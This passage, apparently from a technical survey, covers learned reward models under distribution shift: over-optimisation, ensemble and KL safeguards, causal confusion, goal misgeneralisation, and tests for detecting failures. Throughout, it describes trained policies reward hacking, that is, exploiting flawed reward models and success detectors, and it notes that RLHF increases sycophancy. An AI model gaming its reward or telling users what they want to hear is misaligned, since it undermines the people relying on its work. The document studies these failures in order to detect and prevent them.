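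Another approach leaves the domains distinguishable. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, pretrained image networks on unlabeled data from both domains and then trained them on source labels. They used *contrastive* pretraining, which gives similar features to two altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops, and different features to unrelated pictures. This did as well as or better than strong adversarial methods. A classifier could identify the domain from its features with 8% error, compared with 14% for domain-adversarial features, so the method didn't succeed by matching the two domains' features. Their explanation is that cropping or recolouring a photograph of a clock may make it resemble a sketch of a clock or a photograph of a butterfly, but seldom a sketch of a butterfly. The network therefore learns the object and the style as separate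 features, and a rule learned from sketches also works on photographs.

This condition doesn't always hold. *Connect Later* (2024) reports that contrastive pretraining worked far less well on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras than on tissue images, and that measurements showed the wildlife data violated the condition.

*GRAM* (2025) reports a related benefit for a reward model trained first on unlabeled responses and then on a small labeled set. With 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries, the model did better when its 100,000 unlabeled examples included summaries than when summaries were filtered out. These labels came from the target task, so the method reduces the need for target labels but doesn't remove it. DIAL's simpler baseline, which trained on next-word prediction on target text, used no target labels, but it beat source-only training only on the essays.

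### Moving preferences between languages

English preferences can also be reused without matching embeddings. Wu and Choudhury cite two 2024 studies that found strong transfer from reward models trained in one language to others without adaptation. Their own source-only model was useful in the new languages, and for Chinese answers from one forum it equalled the model trained with target labels, so DIAL offered no improvement.

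*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) starts from a language model already trained on English preferences. The model contains an implicit reward, which is roughly how much that training increased the probability of a given response. The method pairs an English instruction with responses in another language, scores the responses with the implicit reward, and trains the model on the resulting preferences. It then repeats the process with the improved model. Because the instruction stays in English and the responses aren't translations, the method avoids machine translation errors, which were present in DIAL's test data.

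Both methods assume that readers in every language want the same things. That is plausible for whether an answer is correct, but much less so for how blunt it should be. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trains a policy directly on labeled preferences from one domain and unannotated text from another. The shifts it considers include differences in "implicit preference criteria," which unannotated text can't reveal.

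*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests this kind of transfer with no target data in training. A weak reward model learns from human labels, then labels more comparisons to train a stronger one, all within a single domain. The paper tests the stronger model on held-out comparisons from that domain and on comparisons from other domains. The first test measures only whether the model learned the source preferences, so a team with a DIAL-style model also needs the second, which means collecting a few hundred labels from native readers in the target language.

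## Training a policy on a reward that may be wrong

After a team extends its reward to the unlabeled conditions, it still has to train a policy on the predictions, and training tends to favor actions whose predicted reward is too high. Suppose the mug robot has 100 ways to let go of a mug, all with a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model's score for each is off by a random amount, typically about 0.1. The errors average out to roughly zero, but the robot learns to use the release with the highest score. The highest of 100 such scores is about 0.75 on average, so predicted reward rises by about 0.25 during training while true reward doesn't change.

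### Why a low error on the labels isn't enough

The coverage bound of Tang and colleagues limits the gap between a policy's predicted and true reward. Applying it to two policies gives a limit on regret. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ its predicted one, let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest predicted reward. Since $\hat J(\pi^*)\le\hat J(\hat\pi)$,

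$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\le\big(C(\pi^*)+C(\hat\pi)\big)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[e^2]}$$

The team can make the error on the right small, but training chooses $\hat\pi$, and so it also chooses the coverage coefficient $C(\hat\pi)$.

Suppose 99.9% of the labeled attempts set the mug down gently, and the learned reward model correctly predicts their true reward of 0.9. The other 0.1% drop the mug from above, and the model predicts a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. The mean squared error is only 0.001, but the policy with the highest predicted reward drops every mug and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9.

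A small enough error ensures low regret if every option has some minimum share $m$ of the labels. In a one-step task, no score can then be wrong by more than $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[e^2]/m}$, and regret is at most twice that. With $m=0.001$, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires a mean squared error below $2.5\times10^{-6}$, 400 times smaller than the error in the example. A language model has so many possible responses that the rarest have almost no share of the labels, so no achievable error would be small enough to ensure low regret.

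*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a related result for preference labels by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023). A policy trained on the reward that best fits the comparisons can fail, but one trained on a pessimistic version of that reward succeeds if the labels meet a coverage condition.

### How far to optimise

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). With a gold reward model in place of human raters, they tracked true reward as a language model moved away from its starting point. The gold reward first grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. With $d$ for that square root, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

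$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain is back to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. So a run that continues to $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of its best point has lost everything it gained. The 2024 paper found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

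Aouad and colleagues asked how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons $M$. In their theory, the gain in true reward over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among responses, $K$ is the KL budget and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The best of $n$ normally distributed rewards is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, and choosing it uses at most $\log n$ of KL divergence. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, a budget far above $\log(pM)$ exposes the policy to more errors without further gain.

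They tested how the highest gold reward depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2=0.992$ for the smallest model), although $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990). Under the formula with $p=1$, this 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

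The budget rule doesn't carry over directly to RL. Aouad and colleagues only selected and reweighted responses from the starting model, without training a policy. In an RL run in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100, far above the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is under 15 even for the 2.3 million in that paper's largest dataset. Much of the KL in RL probably comes from changes that don't affect the reward. For example, the earlier answer with 200 slightly shifted word choices already has a KL of about 4.

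### The plant-watering robot

Mohammedalamen and Bowling studied how a learned reward behaves where the agent never sees the true reward. Their simulated robot moves around a 10-by-10 grid with eight plants, each fully dry, partly dry or wet. It earns 1 for watering a plant that isn't wet, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step there is a 5% chance that a randomly chosen plant becomes drier, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The grid has more than $10^{18}$ possible states, far too many for a table, so they used neural networks for both the reward model and the policy's value estimates.

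In their first test, the robot could ask for monitoring at any step, at a cost of 0.2, and saw its reward only when it asked. They compared three ways of handling the missing rewards:

| Missing rewards | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| Filled in by the reward model | To water well and stop asking |
| Counted as zero | To ask at every step |
| Left out of training | To ask whenever it watered |

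Counting missing rewards as zero makes unmonitored watering look worthless, so accepting a 0.2 penalty to see a reward of 1 seems worthwhile. Leaving out the steps with missing rewards prevents the robot from learning what unmonitored watering is worth. The reward model takes the grid and the robot's action as inputs but not the state of the monitor, so it gives watering the same score whether or not it is monitored.

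Next, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room, whatever it did. This problem is formally unsolvable because nothing the robot can observe rules out a different reward on the right. The reward model still scored the right half appropriately, and the robot earned about as much there as on the left. The small difference may come from the walls, which make the two halves look slightly different.

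Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put four cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus loses 1 point, but the robot never saw that penalty. Three input channels describe the plant type in each cell, and they read [1,1,0] for an ordinary plant and [0,1,1] for a cactus. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling call *overgeneralisation*. The labels gave the reward model no reason to treat either cacti or the right half differently, and its extrapolation happened to be correct only for the right half.

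### Training on the worst of several models

Their remedy comes from Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*. The team trains an ensemble of reward models on the same labels, each from a different random start. The models should agree where the labels settle the answer and may disagree elsewhere. *k-of-N optimisation* then repeats these steps:

1. Draw $N$ reward models at random from the ensemble.
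2. Compute the current policy's return under each.
3. Improve the policy under the $k$ models that give it the lowest return.

The policy trains on the average of the models when $k=N$, and on something close to the worst case when $k=1$ and $N$ is large.

Suppose the robot can water a strange plant or go back to a familiar one, and three models score the two actions as follows:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of all three | Average of worst two | Worst |
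|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water the strange plant | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.27 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Go back to the familiar plant | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A robot trained on model A or model B alone would water the strange plant. If it is trained on the average of all three models, it narrowly prefers the familiar plant, and smaller values of $k$ widen the margin. If model C gives −0.5 instead of −1, the decision depends on $k$. The average of all three is then 0.43, so the robot waters the strange plant, but the average of the worst two is 0.15, so with $k=2$ it doesn't. If model C gives 0.5, all three models score the strange plant above the familiar one, and the robot waters it even with $k=1$.

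The method ranks the models by the return of the whole policy, which can make the agent less cautious. In the 2021 experiments, the agent earned 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly, 0 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for asking for help. It was then shown pictures of clothing. With $k=1$ and $N=20$, the agent asked for help on 29% of the clothing pictures when it trained one policy for all of them together, and on 89% when it trained separately for each picture. An agent with a single reward model asked for help less than 2% of the time. Training on all the pictures together can reduce caution because the model that gives the lowest return for the whole set may still give a high score to an answer about a particular picture.

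Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested the method on a grid where the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar types of plants. They trained 500 reward models, which took about 83 hours on a fifth of a graphics processor. The table gives the number of waterings per episode, averaged over 30 seeds.

| Plant | One reward model | $k=10$, $N=10$ | $k=5$, $N=10$ | $k=1$, $N=10$ |
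|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar, type [1,0,0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar, type [1,1,1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The policies almost never watered any of the other three unfamiliar types. Type [1,0,0] is the exact opposite of a cactus, which may be why a single reward model rated it so highly.

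Most of the improvement on that type came from averaging rather than caution. Going from one model to the average of ten removed 2.78 of the 3.26 waterings that the most cautious policy avoided. The figure of 4.01 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02, presumably because some single models gave the plant a high reward and others didn't. The paper counts waterings but gives no true reward for the unfamiliar plants, so the results show that the policy became more cautious, but not whether that improved its true reward.

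### What caution costs

The most cautious policy watered ordinary plants about 12% less often than the ensemble's own average in both halves, even though the extrapolation to ordinary plants was correct. The single-model policy watered ordinary plants less often than the ensemble policies did, but the team trained the ensemble policies with a different algorithm, so the ensemble's average is the fairer baseline.

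The stricter worst-case rule of Kazemipour and colleagues would lead to a worse result in the half-room test. It would count every step on the right as −1, so the robot would stay on the left and let four plants dry out.

A cautious agent also needs enough labels to learn which choice is safe. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the digit test with noisy rewards and only 1% of the images. Lowering $k$ no longer made the agent ask for help more often, because the models hadn't learned that asking for help always gives a reward of about 0.25. With 10% of the images, lowering $k$ did make the agent ask more often, and the effect was stronger than with all the images.

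### KL penalties, disagreement penalties and early stopping

The usual safeguard for a language model is the KL penalty on drift from its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ the weight on the penalty, the best policy under the predicted reward $\hat r$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In the earlier example, dropping the mug starts at 0.1% of attempts and scores 1, while setting it down scores 0.9. With $\beta=0.1$, drops rise only to 0.27%, but they reach 13% with $\beta=0.02$ and 96% with $\beta=0.01$. The penalty would limit a release that really was worth 1 just as much, because it depends only on how rare the behaviour was at the start.

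An ensemble can be more selective, since it lowers the reward only where its members disagree. The usual rules are to take the average, take the minimum, or subtract a penalty that grows with the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

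The average is over the reward models' scores $r$. For scores of 1, 0.8 and −1, a very large $\beta$ gives their mean, 0.27, and a $\beta$ near zero gives their minimum, −1. With $\beta=1$ the result is −0.16, which is close to the −0.14 obtained by subtracting the variance divided by $2\beta$ from the mean.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking* compared these safeguards using gold reward models. Its ensemble penalized disagreement among three reward models. SignCert-PO, the paper's own method, reduces the influence of a response when a small change to the reward model's last layer would move the response's score to the other side of its group's average. The table gives win rates against human-written reference responses.

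| Task and model | Before RL | RL with one reward model | Ensemble with penalty | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
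| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summary tasks, and on one it did worse than no RL. On the chatbot tasks, RL with one reward model made the policy worse, while RL with the ensemble left it about as good as it was before RL. Each member of the ensemble was smaller than the single model, to keep the total size equal. This put the ensemble at a disadvantage, although larger members didn't help with Pythia 1B. Four of the six ensemble results come from one run. Coste and colleagues had earlier found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, so the benefit seems to depend on the set-up.

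SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. With Pythia 1B, the gold reward collapsed at a penalty weight of 0.001, both with and without SignCert-PO. At weights of 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO beat ordinary RL with the same penalty.

Early stopping requires no extra training, but a team needs to know when to stop. In the run that peaked at a KL divergence of about 100, stopping at the peak would have avoided the later fall, though the gold reward would still have been lower than SignCert-PO's final gold reward. The experimenters could see the peak because they had the gold model. In an unlabeled condition, the predicted reward keeps rising past that point, so a team would need some fresh labels to detect the peak. The plant-watering robot's results also favor stopping early. After about 6 million steps, its reward declined and it began asking for monitoring again, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling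 tentatively attribute to neural networks losing their ability to learn.

### When every model makes the same mistake

All these ensemble methods rely on disagreement to reveal errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when the errors are correlated. If $J$ models have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ with an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the ensemble's average error and the expected disagreement between its members are

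$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

As the correlation between the models' errors rises, the average error grows while the disagreement shrinks, so a penalty on disagreement is weakest where the shared mistakes are largest. In tests of language-model evaluators, four models reduced the error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

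They also tested ensembles on school mathematics problems, using a small language model to write 32 answers to each. Choosing answers by the average score of five evaluators gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems. For another 27%, at least one of the 32 answers was correct but was not chosen. Averaging did slightly better than using one evaluator, and neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing disagreement clearly beat it. The test covers one task, and the model that wrote the answers was very weak.

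Correlated errors are hard to avoid when every model learns from the same labels. If all the laboratory's successes happen in bright light, each member of the mug robot's ensemble can learn to reward bright light. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before they train on preferences, though even those members shared some mistakes.

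The cacti are a likely case of a shared mistake. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report the ensemble only for the grid where the robot could see the penalty for watering a cactus, not for the grid where it overgeneralised. If cacti appear only in the unmonitored half, all 500 models might score them like ordinary plants, and a policy trained by k-of-N optimisation would then water them whatever the value of $k$. Afrin and Shihab prove that such an error can't be detected from the scores alone. If cacti did need water, the models would produce exactly the same scores and be right. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the ensemble, such as one observed reward for watering a cactus.

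## Testing an extrapolated reward and recognising its failures

Testing an extrapolated reward means collecting a few true outcomes in the new conditions, such as the reward for watering a cactus, preferably from the conditions where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. The known failures help identify those conditions.

### Rewards tied to something that accompanied success

A reward model can learn a feature that correlated with success in the labeled data without causing it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this *causal confusion* in three simulated tasks. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy to generate runs that ranged from skilled to very poor, then used the true reward to label the better run in each pair. They trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons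 and a policy on the model's scores. For comparison, they trained a second policy on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned reward of the first policy | Learned reward of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-link arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
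| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In most of the feeding runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which changes sign behind the mouth, instead of the absolute distance. For example, if it gives reasonable scores of −20 to a spoon 20 centimetres in front of the mouth and 0 to a spoon at the mouth, it gives +10 to a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The test comparisons came from the same kind of runs as the training data, so they couldn't expose the mistake.

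A policy can do badly because training failed to find the behaviour that the reward model favours, or because the reward model favours bad behaviour. In the first case, a known good policy would get a higher predicted reward than the failing one. The last two columns of the table show the opposite in all three tasks, so the problem was the reward. A team can run the same test in a home by having a person steer the arm through the task a few times. If the robot's visibly worse attempts score higher than the person's, more practice on that reward won't help. The comparison is imperfect because a steered arm may move differently in ways that affect the score.

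Removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the confusing input was the distance between spoon and mouth, which the true reward depends on. Missing inputs were worse. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward fed the patient 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. So the reward model may need an input that the policy can do without.

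Tien and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted how well the resulting policy behaved. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

### A capable policy with the wrong goal

A policy can also fail when its training reward was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end.

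They call this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a run $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first averages over reward functions $R$ that the agent might be pursuing, and the second over fixed rules of behaviour $d$ with no goal. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the true reward is low and the first explanation is more probable. In a small gridworld, a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position was about eight million times more probable under the first explanation. A policy that got lost when started from a new position was about 20 times more probable under the second. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge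 that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Teams therefore have to look for the failure by moving the goal, and they need a baseline to interpret the result. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple baseline agent. Avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference, so the standard agent's score isn't clear evidence of partial success.

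The team should test both the policy and the critic, the network that scores its behaviour, because the two can learn different shortcuts. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 runs that reached it, because the policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

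More varied training helps. Agents went for the coin much more often in the test when coins were placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, the agent kept relying on location until the region that could contain the goal was quite large.

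If the laboratory shelf is always at the left end of the bench, the mug robot may learn to go left. A correct reward model would give low scores to its attempts in a home where the shelf is elsewhere. But a reward model trained on the same bench may also have learned that left is good, and then its predictions would not reveal the failure. In causal confusion, the predicted reward is high, so low scores from a correct reward model would distinguish the robot's failure from that one.

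### Policies that fool a success detector

A policy trained with a learned success detector finds whatever the detector mistakes for success. This still happens with large pretrained models. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a nut-assembly task using only a vision-language model's scores as the reward. False positives made the predicted reward rise throughout training, but the policy never completed the task.

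In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared the highest progress that a reward model predicted with the highest true reward that the policy achieved. High predicted progress with low true reward indicates that the policy is exploiting the model, which is called *reward hacking*. If both are low, the model correctly scores the task as unfinished, but its scores are too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. The two cases need different fixes, and only the second can be identified from the predicted reward alone.

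Across 40 tasks, the policies started from random behaviour and learned from the scores alone. With GPT-5 as the reward model, they reached 50% success on 7 tasks, and their failures came mainly from reward hacking. With SOLE-R1, which was trained for the purpose, they reached that level on 24 tasks, and their failures more often came from weak signals. The mistakes that recurred in all the models were missing a brief event, misjudging an object partly out of view, and giving credit for being near the goal. A version of SOLE-R1 trained only on expert videos was much easier to exploit, which fits *RoboReward*'s finding that artificial failures in the training data improve accuracy.

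Raising the detector's confidence threshold can reduce false positives. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if a fine-tuned vision-language model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8. This produced substantially fewer false positives than using the model's yes-or-no answer directly. A higher threshold can't remove false positives that the model scores as highly as real successes.

### Failures that pass the usual checks

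Teams usually trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and the policy's success rate rises in training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, describe a failure that passes both checks. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The starting policy did so in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed the task and opened the upper drawer instead. They then trained it further on several rewards:

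| Reward used for further training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, the model of Liang and colleagues | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| The larger *RoboReward* model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The pattern also appeared when the policies were transferred to a physical arm without further training. Wrong-drawer failures were 8.3% of attempts before the extra training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion record. Success rose after both kinds of training.

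Robometer had looked accurate on the starting policy's attempts. Its AUROC, the probability that a random success outscores a random failure, was 0.850. That figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

$$A=\lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, about 17%. Against those failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, close to chance. The formula implies an AUROC of about 0.91 against the other 83%, most of which were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved little.

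The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi\propto\pi_0\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, explains why both outcomes grew. As the penalty weight $\beta$ comes down from a very large value, the share $p(c)$ of attempts with outcome $c$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r]$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so successes and wrong-drawer failures grew at nearly the same relative rate, while other failures became less common. With strong optimisation, the highest-scoring attempts come to dominate. In some experiments these were mostly wrong-drawer failures, so the success rate fell.

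The rule requires only the starting policy's attempts, so a team can apply it before training:

1. Run the starting policy in the test conditions.
2. Have a person, or a simulator, sort the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

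In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and sometimes stacked a similar one. It chose a cube by position, so a wrong stack mostly replaced a right one, and the relevant comparison was between wrong and right stacks. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its prediction held in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made it before training in seven of them. The studies cover only two tasks. The check finds only failures for which the team has a category, so it makes sense to watch the highest-scoring failures before choosing the categories.

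A flagged reward needs to change, since gentler training only slows the growth of the failures. In simulation, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original position after each attempt, then rendered the images again and scored the new ones, so moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, and on the physical arm the resulting policies made about as few of these failures as policies trained on true completion. Giving zero reward whenever another object moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

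*RoboReward* found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it, which seems to conflict with these results. But that experiment compared checkpoints of a model from different stages of training, including the untrained original, so the differences in accuracy were probably large. It also measured only success, which rose in the drawer task too. Accuracy can help in choosing between reward models without revealing a particular mistake that training will amplify.

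Language models show a similar effect. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues used the same condition to explain how RLHF increases sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Shapira's group confirmed the predicted direction by choosing the highest-scoring of several responses.

### Holding out whole conditions

A team can first test an extrapolated reward with the labels it already has. Suppose the mug team has 200 labeled images from each of five laboratory rooms. If it holds out a random fifth of the images, the reward model will have trained on images from every room in the test, and it may score 94%. If the team instead trains on four rooms, tests on the fifth and repeats this for each room, the results might be 94%, 92%, 91%, 90% and 63%. The average is 86%, but the 63% is more useful because the team can then look for what is different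 about that room.

The second test is closer to what will happen in a home, but a thousand images from five rooms still sample only five rooms. More images from the same rooms won't make the estimate for a sixth much more reliable. The rooms also need to differ as homes do, and rooms with the same bench and cameras would not.

The team can also choose held-out cases that a suspected shortcut would get wrong. Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on objects with names similar to the training object's, objects that looked similar, and groups that people might sort in more than one way. For example, people could sort a metal paintbrush, a wooden pencil and a screwdriver by use, putting the paintbrush with the pencil, or by material, putting it with the screwdriver. A random selection of household objects might include few cases like these.

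### Changing one thing at a time

When a reward model fails in a new home, the lighting, the shelf, the mug and the camera angle may all have changed. To find the cause, the team can change one of them in the laboratory, where it can still measure the reward. The easiest changes to test are those that should not affect the reward, because the team can check that the scores stay the same without collecting new labels.

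Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, did this with the wording of instructions. They took 2,390 recordings of real robots and wrote about nine paraphrases of the instruction for each, 21,673 in all. They kept a paraphrase only if none of three language models found a change of meaning. Each reward model then graded every recording from 1 to 5 under each wording of its instruction. The table gives the share of recordings that received both a failing grade (1 or 2) and a passing grade (4 or 5).

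| Reward model | Synonyms | Rearranged sentence | Goal described instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboReward*, smaller model | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |

The measure is severe, because one contradictory grade among nine is enough to count. Under the last kind of rewording, a single paraphrase reversed GPT-5.1's original verdict about 10% of the time. The *RoboReward* models also had an advantage, because the recordings come from that project's own benchmark. Still, when Jeung and colleagues had reward models choose the best of several recordings, models with more contradictions chose worse ones, even when their average errors were similar.

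Changing one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when conditions are combined. In the cube-stacking task, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube the robot used. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, wrong stacks fell to zero and task success rose to 88%. Training also eliminated wrong stacks when the right cube was back in its first position and the wrong cube was blue in half of the attempts. Testing only one arrangement could have led a team to conclude either that the reward model worked or that it failed.

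### Ranking policies by predicted and true outcomes

A reward model's job is to steer training towards better policies, so the team should also test whether it can tell which policies are better. Suppose the mug team watches 20 attempts by each of four policies in a home:

| Policy | Average predicted reward | True success |
|---|---|---|
| A person steering the arm | 0.70 | 95% |
| Policy from the laboratory | 0.45 | 50% |
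| After one week of practice at home | 0.62 | 65% |
| After four weeks of practice at home | 0.81 | 40% |

The two rankings agree on the first three policies, giving a Kendall's tau of 1. They disagree on all three comparisons involving the fourth, so tau for the whole table is 0. The reward model would have passed a test that left out the fourth policy, which was the most heavily trained. Similarly, in Tien and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained on the learned reward scored highest on that reward and performed worst.

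Twenty attempts per policy can't reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 65% one, but they can expose a reversal as large as the one between 95% and 40%. The team should choose policies that cover a wide range of behaviour, including some it expects to be bad.

### Fifty labels from the new condition

Eventually someone has to judge attempts in the homes. Suppose a person compares 50 pairs of the robot's home attempts and the reward model agrees with 45 of the choices. That gives an accuracy of 90%, but the sample is small. With $\hat p=0.9$, $n=50$ and $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval, Wilson's formula gives

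$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\approx0.871\pm0.085$$

or about 79% to 96%. If the model's accuracy was 95% in the laboratory, this audit can't show whether it has got worse. It does rule out an accuracy near 50%, which would have meant that the reward had stopped working altogether. With 180 correct out of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%.

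The five errors deserve more attention than the percentage, because they may all be of one kind. Suppose five of the 50 pairs contrasted the right mug with the wrong one, and the model got exactly those wrong. Its accuracy would then be 45 out of 45 on the other pairs (interval starting at 92%) and 0 out of 5 on the wrong-mug pairs (interval ending at 43%). A team that expects such a failure should include more wrong-mug pairs, say 25, and report the two accuracies separately.

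How the team collects the labels matters as well:

- The pairs should come from several homes, because 50 pairs from one kitchen say little about the next.
- The person judging should not see the predicted scores.
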